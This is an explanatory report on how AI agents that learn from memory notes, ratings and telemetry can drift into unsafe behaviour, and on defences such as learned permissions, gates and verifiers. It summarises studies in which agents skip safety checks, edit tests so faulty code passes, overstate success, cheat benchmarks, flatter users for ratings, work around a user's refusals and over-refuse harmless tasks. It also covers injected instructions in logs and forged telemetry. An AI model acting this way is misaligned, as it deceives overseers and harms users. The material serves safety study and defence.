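Real users are good at exposing a failure when they can see it and don't like it. Someone who gets a broken tool call or a pointless question knows at once that the work isn't done. Coding often meets this condition because programs either run or don't, but not always. Rogero describes a 2026 study by Transluce, a research organisation, of real coding sessions in which agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. The study rated nearly 2% as severe. In the simulated therapy conversations, users saw what the chatbot was doing and were pleased with it, so their ratings would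 never have led to a bug report.

Composer's users respond within about an hour of an edit. That is long enough to notice code that crashes, but a security hole may not cause trouble until the following year.

Problems are also harder to notice when they affect fewer people. Composer asked too many questions across the whole product, so the trend showed up in a single chart. If a loophole instead halved editing for only 2% of users, the overall rate would fall by 1%, which is easy to miss among the other changes of a busy week. Sampling can help, since 100 random conversations have an 87% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 2% of the total. A human or model judge would probably recognise harm as blatant as that in the therapy setting, but in the booking and risky-advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag the harmful conversations.

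Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, so users will respond less often but judge a finished result, which should make their feedback harder to game. However, the company is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. Those versions would fit their users better, but they would also have more information about who those users are, which is the information the simulated chatbot used to pick out its 2%.

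## Lessons kept in memory and instructions

The simulated chatbot became manipulative because researchers trained its weights on users' ratings. The operations agents from AWS and Microsoft keep their weights fixed and learn by writing notes and skills (saved procedures for reuse). These agents are designed to keep such lessons, so the open question in the argument's third premise is whether they also apply the lessons where they don't fit.

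### How one event becomes a general rule

Suppose an engineer asks the checkout agent to delete an old test file. The agent asks for confirmation, and the engineer replies that it needn't keep asking. The agent notes in its session summary that the engineer dislikes interruptions, and stores the lesson "do not ask before taking actions". Three weeks later it retrieves the lesson while changing the bank account that receives the shop's card payments, and makes the change without asking. The engineer's reply was sensible and the summary was roughly accurate, but when the agent turned the summary into a rule, it left out that the reply was about deleting a test file.

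In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had AI models each carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file, while a scripted user told the model in one of six ways to stop asking. Each model wrote its own notes, which the researchers then loaded into fresh sessions with riskier tasks where a check would have revealed a reason to stop, such as a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. A model acting as judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

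Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of attempts. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of attempts, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. The notes came only from coding chores but did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding. The user had asked only for fewer interruptions, but the agents also skipped safety checks they could have run by themselves.

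Liang and colleagues describe the fault in terms of scope, the set of situations a lesson covers. Write $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the original history $H$ justifies the lesson, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ for those that the stored memory $m$ covers. The memory is too broad if

$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset,$$

meaning that it covers at least one situation the history doesn't justify. Suppose that acting without asking is right only for throwaway files, and that these make up one in twenty of the agent's jobs. A note that omits the words "for throwaway files" is then wrong for the other 95%.

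The models usually omitted such words. On a five-level scale of how much a note permits, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Better notes would fix only part of the problem. Even with the full transcript of the chore, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of attempts, because they inferred a broader rule as they read. The breadth of a note also did not consistently predict how much harm it caused, which makes it harder for an operator to find dangerous notes by reading them.

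Another experiment is closer to a coding agent's daily work. In ten sessions, the agent rightly updated an out-of-date test for correct, locked code. The researchers then gave it 50 cases in which the locked code was broken and the test was right, so it should have left the test failing and reported the problem. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown role an administrator's rights. Across five models, agents with notes made 60 attempts at this case and in 33 of them changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. Agents without memory did so in none of 15 attempts.

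Across all the cases, 79% of the disabled tests still made the same check but now expected the faulty answer. The same edit had been correct ten times before, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for routine maintenance. If somebody later repairs the code, the test will fail. Condensing the history into notes caused much of the problem here. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of attempts with notes and in under 1% with transcripts.

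A more capable model isn't reliably safer. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, similar notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for the more capable Fable 5 went from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues worked mostly with one family of models, designed the risky scenarios to provoke failure, and loaded the notes into every session. A product that retrieves only relevant notes might do better, though deciding which notes are relevant also means judging where each one applies.

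### Refusals and ratings

Shao, Ren and colleagues found a related effect a year earlier in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the stored strategies.

They also tested how agents use a record of past ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and user feedback followed by a new request. In one, a medical assistant whose calming advice had earned good ratings suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The last row of the table averages seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

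| Outcome | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Chose a highly rated action that harmed the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The warning was an added instruction that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently. It reversed 28% of the fall in refusals and 38% of the rise in harmful code, and prevented 28% of the harmful choices. That is a useful improvement from two sentences, but the agent still goes wrong in half the rating cases. Shao and colleagues wrote those histories by hand to be misleading, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a bad history, not how often one arises.

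They also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 simulated rounds, testing it on ten requests after every tenth round. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe, so an operator watching for a gradual trend would get no warning. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds produce high ratings. Ten requests per check is a small sample, but such a sudden change is plausible because a single note can change every later decision.

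Saved tools can cause trouble in the same way. One agent wrote a program to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the program on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that can identify a patient. In 25 pairs of tasks across eight models, the agents reused an insecure tool, or used a secure one insecurely, in 65.5% of the second tasks on average.

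In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only. The share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on browser tasks, it rose from 17% to 23%. To check whether the longer prompt had simply distracted the models, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with memories, 38% with the extra instructions and 37% with neither.

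The content of the memories was therefore responsible. Lessons from successful tasks describe how to get something done, and an agent that reads several of them becomes more inclined to act. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe. If the checkout agent recorded all its repairs but none of the nights when it should have left the service alone and woken an engineer, its notes would be lopsided in the same way.

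### Variation between runs

These experiments compare agents with and without memory, but two agents with the same memory system can also end up different. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) re-examined the two memory methods that Zhao and colleagues had used. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful runs, and ReasoningBank saves more general insights from successes and failures. Most earlier work had reported a single run with the tasks in a fixed order, whereas this team ran each setup three times on three sets of web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5 mini.

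In 17 of 24 comparisons, pass rates varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap was about 10 points, or five tasks in a group of only 48.

An early accident can be enough to make two runs diverge. When a map website failed to load, an agent estimated the distance between two places with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent saved the formula in memory. The earlier it did so, the more often it used the formula on later tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues' worry that copies of a learning system might drift apart therefore seems reasonable, although Ye and colleagues measured task success and not safety.

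The order of the tasks also mattered. The main benchmark usually begins with easy tasks, of which an agent without memory passes about 75%, and moves on to ones where it passes fewer than 40%. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the average pass rate by 1.5 points, which could be chance. A shop's incidents don't arrive in order of difficulty, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's pass rate fell 4.5 points below that of the agent without memory.

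Many of the bad lessons came from missing information. The agents could only click and type in a browser, but the module that writes their memories wasn't told this, so it kept saving advice to use a programming interface. The team gave the module the scoring criteria, the website's error messages and a clearer description of what the agent could do. These additions recovered 31% of the loss. In one shuffled order, they raised the pass rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent achieved without memory.

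### Memories that made agents safer

Stored experience can also make an agent more careful. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' work and controlled what went into memory. Memories of refusing such tasks limited the rate of harmful behaviour, even when the agents also had memories of carrying them out. But the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

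*Nociception as a Control Primitive*, named after the body's sense of injury, gives agents a deliberately lopsided memory. For each situation $z$, the agent keeps the worst harm signal it has ever received there:

$$P_{t+1}(z)=\max\big(P_t(z),\,i_t(z)\big),$$

where $i_t(z)$ is the strength of the signal at time $t$. A separate record of safety grows with each uneventful visit and fades when the visits stop. The agent avoids a situation, and others like it, to the extent that the remembered harm exceeds the remembered safety. In one test with a fleet of machines, *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026) reports that this memory alone cut the share written off from 57% to zero. In two other settings, retained memory helped in one and had a cost in the other.

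This memory also generalises from a single event, but its errors are less harmful, because an agent that wrongly avoids a safe place loses some useful work, while one that wrongly skips a confirmation may send money to a thief.

*Event-Centric World Modeling with Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that move through physical space. Its agent lowers the reliability score of any memory linked to a collision or a near miss. Collisions and warnings declined overall as the tests got harder, even though the whole model was not retrained. Both systems learned from physical harm, which is much harder to misinterpret than a five-star rating.

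An outside reviewer can supply a similar correction. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *ANCHOR* (2026), a separate language model criticises each stage of an agent's self-training, and the system merges its comments into the agent's standing instructions. For the agent R-Zero-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 12.8% to 7.9%. On a test based on Shao and colleagues' rating cases, the agent resisted the misleading history in 73.2% of cases, up from 34.1%. A fixed set of written rules helped less, with rates of 11.2% and 43.9%. The agent's weights were also changing throughout, so the gain doesn't come from instructions alone.

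In *Live-Evo* (2026), an agent repeats a failed task using the proposed lesson and saves the lesson only if the score improves by a statistically significant margin. Lessons that later make results worse lose influence. This method would probably have removed much of the useless advice about programming interfaces. It would not remove the checkout agent's note about raising the time limit, because raising the limit does reduce the timeout count every time.

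### Records that outsiders can write

So far, every lesson has come from records that nobody falsified. But a shop's telemetry includes text and events from customers' devices, and some of the devices' owners want the agent to learn something false.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked in the past. An attacker sends false failure reports about a sound encryption library and false success reports about a malicious one. The agent's statistics then favour the malicious library, which it recommends to later users. The attacker needs no access to the model or its instructions.

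They recommend three checks for this case. Operators can compare the events that clients sent with those that arrived, which exposes tampering in between. Operators can also check whether a single customer or access key accounts for a large share of the results, such as 90% of the failures reported for one tool. Finally, they can log every change to the definition of success, since an attacker who can redefine an error as a success doesn't need to forge reports.

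Genuine events can also contain false content. Cloud providers faithfully record text chosen by the person making a request, such as file names and the strings programs use to identify themselves. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) warn in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that an AI reading such a log may take this text for an instruction. They propose separating the fields the provider fills in from those the client supplies, linking events using only the provider's fields, and shortening the client's text and clearly marking it as data before a model sees it. Their prototype links events this way but doesn't yet handle the client's text safely, which they consider a condition for using it in production.

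A source record on each note makes these defences much more useful. For each lesson, the shop would store which events it came from, who produced them, which version of the agent wrote the lesson, and when. It would also log which notes the agent read before each decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of tracking so that operators can spot a memory that repeatedly appears before unsafe responses. If a customer's account turns out to be fraudulent, the shop can find every note that relied on it.

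Before saving a lesson, the agent can also check that different kinds of telemetry agree. If failure reports for the encryption library rise, the server's own measurements should show more errors, and traces should show requests failing inside that library. A rise in reports alone is suspicious. Suppose each of the three sources is misleading one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will be misleading one time in a thousand. But if the same program on the customer's device produces all three, they will all be misleading one time in ten, so their agreement adds no evidence.

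Even independent sources can agree on something misleading. An attacker who slows down a service creates accurate records of a slow service, but those records don't identify the cause. The same problem can arise without an attacker. Metrics, logs and traces would all correctly show that timeouts fell after the checkout agent raised its time limit.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey AI in network and computer operations. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read records and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations by themselves. They ask for safeguards outside the agent as well as good evidence. A false record does limited damage when an engineer reads the diagnosis, but considerably more when the agent acts on the record and saves the result as a lesson.

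### Readable notes or changed weights?

Many safety researchers would rather have agents learn through text than through weight updates, because people can read text, limit its effects and delete it. A filter can also inspect what the agent kept, not only what it saw. The experiments suggest how much each of these advantages helps.

Reading the notes helps most with those that are plainly wrong, such as advice to use an interface the agent doesn't have. It is less reliable for notes that were true when the agent wrote them. The note "solution file is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test" doesn't look malicious, and the notes that Liang and colleagues studied would pass any filter for harmful content.

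Limits on an agent's actions still apply when nobody notices a bad note in its memory. *Mimir* (2026) describes an agent that controls irrigation and learns from each season. Its memory can influence what it proposes, but cannot relax a safety bound, change how the system scores proposals, or bypass the fixed procedure that selects one. With similar limits, the payment system would require confirmation even if the checkout agent concluded that nobody wants to confirm anything. A bad lesson can still do harm within the limits.

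Deleting a note may not undo its effects. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One uses it once and saves nothing. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score and reuses it, and a later model may then train on the resulting work. Deleting the skill after that would not remove the habit from the new model. In the shop, deleting the note about timeouts would leave the thirty-second limit in place, along with any test the agent had changed to allow it.

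*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found that most of the work covers what enters memory, what the agent retrieves, and how to stop an immediate failure. Few studies test whether operators can repair everything an agent derived from a bad memory, or whether the problem returns once learning resumes. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a weakness, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place the lesson might resurface.

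The main objection to keeping lessons as text is that text is easy to copy. A file of notes is small, and an agent with ordinary file access can pass it to another agent, whereas copying weights requires access to a very large file and the means to run it. Companies also have good reasons to pool what their agents learn. Suppose 200 shops use the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance per month of writing a dangerously broad note. If each shop keeps its own notes, about two shops a month will get one. If they all share one set of notes, there is an 87% chance each month that at least one such note becomes available to all 200.

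Lessons can also spread without a shared memory. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok for a time called itself "MechaHitler" on X, where it could read its own earlier posts and people's replies. Coding agents working on the same project read one another's code and comments, so a habit can pass between them even if each has a private memory.

Weight updates spread too, and faster than notes. When Cursor releases a new version of Composer, every user gets whatever it learned. But new weights normally go through one company's release process, with at least some tests, and the company can stop them there, while a note can pass from agent to agent without any release. An operator can narrow this gap by testing a shared note before other agents can read it, as it would test a software release.

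Weights are harder to repair than text. Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated. Safety declined gradually during training, and a round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe-response rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%. When lessons are kept as text, the operator can switch off the memory, which is a cruder remedy but works better. Doing so returned the agents in these experiments to their original behaviour, with almost no unsafe actions in the permission tests and none in the rating cases. The shop can rely on this only while the lessons stay in the notes. Once the agent has written them into code, tools or training data, emptying the memory doesn't remove them.

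## Rules and limits written from observed behaviour

Lessons in an agent's notes influence what it tries to do, but a constraint limits what it can do even when those notes are wrong. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the software around the model enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt don't change them. If a constraint is generated from telemetry, however, the software also enforces any mistake carried over from the telemetry, and the agent's notes can't override it.

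Suppose the shop has two months of logs and wants to list what its agent may do. The quickest method is to permit whatever the agent did in that time. The agent looked up delivery addresses 4,000 times, and each query fetched the customer's whole record, including date of birth and phone number. A rule based on the logs would therefore let the agent read whole records, even though the job requires only addresses.

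The log yields a descriptive rule, which records what usually happens. The job yields a prescriptive rule, which states what should happen. Write $O$ for the actions in the log and $S$ for the actions the shop would allow if someone asked. A rule that permits exactly $O$ makes two kinds of error:

- $O\setminus S$, past mistakes that become permissions, such as reading birthdays;
- $S\setminus O$, proper actions that the rule blocks because nobody happened to need them, such as restoring the database from a backup.

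A longer log contains more of the rare but proper actions, so rules written from it block fewer of them. It also contains more mistakes, which the rules then allow.

The agent then goes on fetching whole records, and the next review finds another 4,000 uses of the permission, which appear to justify the rule. AI agents make this worse because their logs overstate what they require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents often choose a tool with more privileges than the task needs.

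### Permissions written from logged refusals

Linux administrators faced this problem well before AI agents did. SELinux, a security layer for Linux, gives every program and file a type, blocks any access that no rule allows, and logs the refusal. A tool called audit2allow reads the refusals and writes rules that would have let those requests through. One of the worked examples in its manual produces this rule:

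`allow myapp_t etc_t:file { getattr open read };`

A rule generated by *audit2allow* can let the program myapp read every file of type `etc_t`, a broad label for system configuration, even if the program needed only one of them. Because the tool builds rules from requests that SELinux refused, it will also write a rule allowing an intruder's request that SELinux was right to block. In the manual page for *audit2allow*, Manoj Srivastava warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes recommended by this utility" and suggests defining new, narrower types instead.

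Adding a permission is often the wrong response to a refusal. Suppose an administrator moves a website's files to the directory `/srv/myweb`, where files carry the general label `var_t`. SELinux blocks the web server's access, and audit2allow would generate a rule letting the server read everything labelled `var_t`. The administrator should relabel the directory instead. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* therefore tells administrators to check for wrong labels first, then for configuration changes not reflected in the SELinux policy, before turning to audit2allow.

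The tool can also write "dontaudit" rules, which keep blocking an access but stop logging the refusal. Srivastava considers this reasonable when a refusal does no harm to the program. But an agent whose goal is fewer logged refusals could meet it by writing these rules while the same accesses were still being refused, which would repeat the checkout agent's fourth remedy.

Claude Code has a similar command, `/fewer-permission-prompts`, for people who are tired of approving the same actions. According to Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, it scans up to 50 recent sessions and discards every command that does more than read or that could run arbitrary code. From the rest, it picks up to 20 that appear at least three times and adds them to the project's list of permitted commands. The filter is set in advance, and the log only determines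 which of the commands that pass it are added, so this is much safer than permitting every frequent command. One weakness is that it counts sessions from all of a user's projects, so commands used often on a hobby website can become permitted in a project that handles payments, where even reading can be harmful.

### Limits learned from recorded runs

In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool for agents in general. They recorded 60 ordinary runs of each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. From these records, their software worked out which tools may follow which, what inputs each tool may receive, and when. In a test on 80 new legitimate runs and 20 with misleading inputs, it caught 18 of the 20 and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80. Because the test included only 20 attacks, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from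 about 1% to 32%.

One of the learned rules lets the research agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the records. If the shop's agent learned its permitted hours this way during two quiet months, the rule would stop it from reading logs during the first serious night-time incident.

The same rule is supposed to confine the agent to text files in two folders. As printed, however, its pattern also matches any text file whose path contains no spaces, so the rule doesn't confine the agent to those folders. A language model had condensed the patterns, and an engineer skimming the rule could miss this because the two folder names look sensible. Abaev and colleagues found that rules learned from only ten runs were often this loose, and that using 60 runs made them tighter.

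They assume that nothing misleading happens while the software is learning. They suggest dropping rare inputs or having staff review them, which helps against a single odd event but not against a mistake the agent makes every day.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) also learns limits from earlier legitimate runs, but it records where each value in an action came from. If an agent sends money to an account number that appears only in a stranger's email, the origin is suspicious however ordinary the transfer looks. Unclear cases go to a language model that compares the action with the user's request. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. On two public test suites, the software blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

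These are good results against outsiders, whose requests differ from the agent's usual work, but an unsafe learning loop changes that usual work. If the checkout agent raised the time limit in most of the recorded incidents, both systems would treat raising it as normal and might flag the agent when it tried to fix the query.

Some designs set permissions without using the log. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates an architecture that computes an agent's permissions from its role, the company's policy and the text of the task when someone assigns the work. An agent told to investigate slow queries would receive no credential for changing prices, even if it had changed prices last month. This works only as well as the policy and the task description.

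### What an approval records

Users' past approvals look like a better basis for permissions than an agent's past actions, because a person made each decision. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations, such as booking a flight. They then predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

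The system correctly predicted users' decisions 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always answering yes. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. It also granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, which is a high rate for sensitive data such as passport numbers.

Accuracy here means agreement with the users, who were sometimes wrong. When the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time, and a predictor that agreed with them perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

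Real approvals may be less careful still. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee said they paid attention at first but stopped caring because the requests were all alike. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. A predictor that approved everything would agree with those users 93% of the time without learning which actions are safe. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

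Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't solve this by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared standing rules with case-by-case approval while 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The standing rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act, and then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

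### A protection that blocked everyone

Telemetry may be safe to use for removing permissions even if it isn't safe to use for granting them. Automatic protection can still go wrong, as an outage in November 2025 shows.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a file listing the traits it uses, called features. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software accepted at most 200.

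On 18 November engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The query that builds the file had never specified which part of the database to read, and it now returned many entries more than once, pushing the file past its limit of 200 features. In Cloudflare's newer software, the code that checked the limit crashed, and visitors saw error pages. In the older software, every request received a score of zero, which marks it as a bot, so customers' bot-blocking rules turned away real people.

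Engineers were updating the database gradually, so each five-minute run produced a good file or a bad one depending on which machines it used. The network kept failing and recovering, and the team at first suspected an attack. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare check that had failed. Core traffic returned after about three hours, once engineers had stopped the automatic updates and restored an older file.

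No AI planned any of this. The limit of 200 was a sensible fixed rule, but the software's response to reaching it caused the damage. The software could have kept using the last working file instead. Cloudflare said it would check its own generated files as strictly as files from users, and add more switches that turn features off everywhere.

Outages like this also lead people to bypass the protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether changes made "just for now" had become permanent.

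### Tighten freely, loosen with approval

One proposal for learning systems is to tighten limits automatically based on telemetry but require approval from somebody outside the loop to loosen them.

There are good reasons to let an agent tighten its own limits but not loosen them. A limit that is too tight usually blocks some work, and the people affected complain, but one that is too loose may lose money or expose private data before anyone notices. An agent that can only tighten its limits can't slowly grant itself new powers, even if an outsider forges its telemetry. Tightening also has to be fast during an incident, and a reviewer may not be awake to approve it.

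The simplest version only adds restrictions, so mistaken ones accumulate. Suppose rules written from telemetry wrongly block 1% of the still-allowed proper actions each week, and nobody restores any. After a year, the agent can take 59% of its proper actions. If reviewers restore 5% of the blocked actions each week, the share settles at about 83%. Complaints may not get actions restored faster, because people who keep meeting refusals learn to work around them.

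*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and so had removed the check entirely. Agents may also find ways around refusals. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with a new method. He could not tell whether that method respected his refusals.

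Tighter rules are also not always safer. A ban on releases during incidents stops the agent from making things worse, but also from undoing the release that caused the incident. A cap on outgoing messages can silence alarms. Keeping fewer logs protects customers' privacy but hides the agent's mistakes. In the AWS outage of October 2025, automatic health checks removed working machines. An attacker could exploit an automatic blocking rule by sending suspicious traffic from a mobile network until the shop blocks everyone on it.

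A better version of the proposal asks what a change would stop, and who could notice. The table applies it to the checkout agent.

| Proposed change | Simple rule | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop restarting the payment service after two failed attempts | Automatic | Automatic, and lapses after a day unless a person renews it |
| Reject all requests from a network that sent odd traffic | Automatic | Automatic for a small share of requests, with a count of blocked customers, until a person decides |
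| Block all releases during an incident | Automatic | Needs approval, because it would also block undoing a release |
| Raise the time limit from two seconds to ten | Needs approval | Needs approval from someone who sees lost orders as well as timeouts, and ends on a set date |

The shop would also list functions that no automatic change may touch, such as alarms, backups, undoing a release and the engineers' own access.

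*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks an agent's requests to the operating system and reuses its decisions only for the rest of that run, so a bad decision doesn't carry over to later runs. *Hedwig* (2026) uses a developer's reactions to learn when a coding agent should check in, but stores hard constraints separately from this learned guidance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 systems, found that few of those from the research literature let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted.

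Approval remains the weak point, because people readily approved overreaching actions in the simulated day. A reviewer will probably do better with three requests a week, each with its evidence, than with three hundred.

### Guardrails that predict harm

The refined rule still needs a way to recognise a dangerous action before it happens. One approach has a language model predict each action's consequences and block actions that look harmful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), with four models acting as the agent under three conditions. The agent either had no predictions, could ask for them as advice, or had to get each checked action past a gate that used them.

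The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent kept within its limits on tools, data and information sharing.

| Acting model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional advice | Safety, gate | Tasks completed, no predictions | Tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
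| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made every model safer on these tasks, by 3 to 10 points, but two of the models completed noticeably less work. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini and fell for the other three models. Compared with using no predictions, the gate used about 6.3 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

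Advice did little to improve safety. On the office tasks, agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their action afterwards, but by the study's count the change improved safety at most 20% of the time.

The team also checked seven models' predictions against recorded runs. Several models stayed fairly accurate overall while missing many of the risky actions, especially when predicting more than one step ahead. If only 5 actions in 100 are risky, for example, a model that calls every action safe is still 95% accurate.

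The most revealing test replaced the predictions with their opposites. With Qwen as the acting model, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text also raised safety by 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. Some of the gate's benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent rather than from the predictions themselves. A team that judged automatic tightening by the safety score alone would keep tightening even as task completion fell.

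### Computing the worst case before use

When engineers can write down how a system behaves, software can calculate the consequences of a rule. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the rules and a program called PRISM to check them.

In their main example, a robot crosses a grid to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.15 each. The language model writes an ordered list of rules, such as "make any move that brings you closer and cannot slip into the obstacle's path". A list may allow several moves in one position, so PRISM finds the worst result that any permitted choice could produce. It accepts the list $R$ for a requirement $\psi$ (for example, reaching the second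 goal before the third) with threshold $\theta$ only if

$$\min_{\sigma\in R}\Pr{}^{\sigma}(\psi)\ \ge\ \theta,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the ways of choosing among the moves that $R$ allows. In one case, a stored list reached 0.793 on a new map where the threshold was 0.8. The system rejected it and asked for another, which reached 0.822, and only then let the robot start.

The language model learns from its failures, but each change it makes has to pass the calculation. One early list avoided the obstacle with a probability of 0.187, below the required 0.7. The feedback included a position where the robot could only move down, with a 15% risk of collision, and the model added a condition ruling out such moves everywhere.

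Lists that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for small grids passed on about 90% of new grids, many of them larger, while the best competing method passed on 77%. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and writing a new one about 13 minutes. No list passed in long games of Pac-Man. When no list passes, the system postpones the run by default, which is safe for a robot but may not suit a shop during a sale. For Pac-Man, the system can instead have PRISM compute a strategy for that game alone, if one exists.

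The calculation is only as good as its model of the world, and nobody has such a model of the shop's customers. Parts of the checkout are simple enough to model, though. Suppose the checkout sends the database at most 300 requests a second, and the database can handle 800. With three retries, each request can become four, so the worst case is 1,200 a second, and a verifier would reject the note that later brought the database down. With one retry, the worst case is 600, which passes. The 300 and the 800 still come from telemetry. If a sale brings 500 requests a second, one retry could produce 1,000, so the shop would have to repeat the check whenever the measurements change, as Arya and colleagues' system does before every run.

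## Ways to learn from production without rewarding influence over it

A worst-case calculation can stop the checkout agent from overloading the database, but it doesn't affect which of the permitted actions the agent learns to prefer. If the shop trains the agent on telemetry that the agent's own actions change, the agent can raise its score by changing the telemetry. Several training methods aim to remove the reward for changing the telemetry, even though the agent's actions still affect it.

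### Scoring forecasts that nobody acted on

Suppose that after each incident the agent forecasts whether the fault will return within a week if the engineers only restart the service. When the agent says yes, the engineers patch the code instead. One kind of fault returns after 60% of restarts and 20% of patches, so the agent should say yes. But if every forecast is scored against what happened, "yes" is right only 20% of the time, because the patch usually works. "No" leads to a restart and is right 40% of the time. Training on these scores would teach the agent to say no, even though this fault usually returns after a restart.

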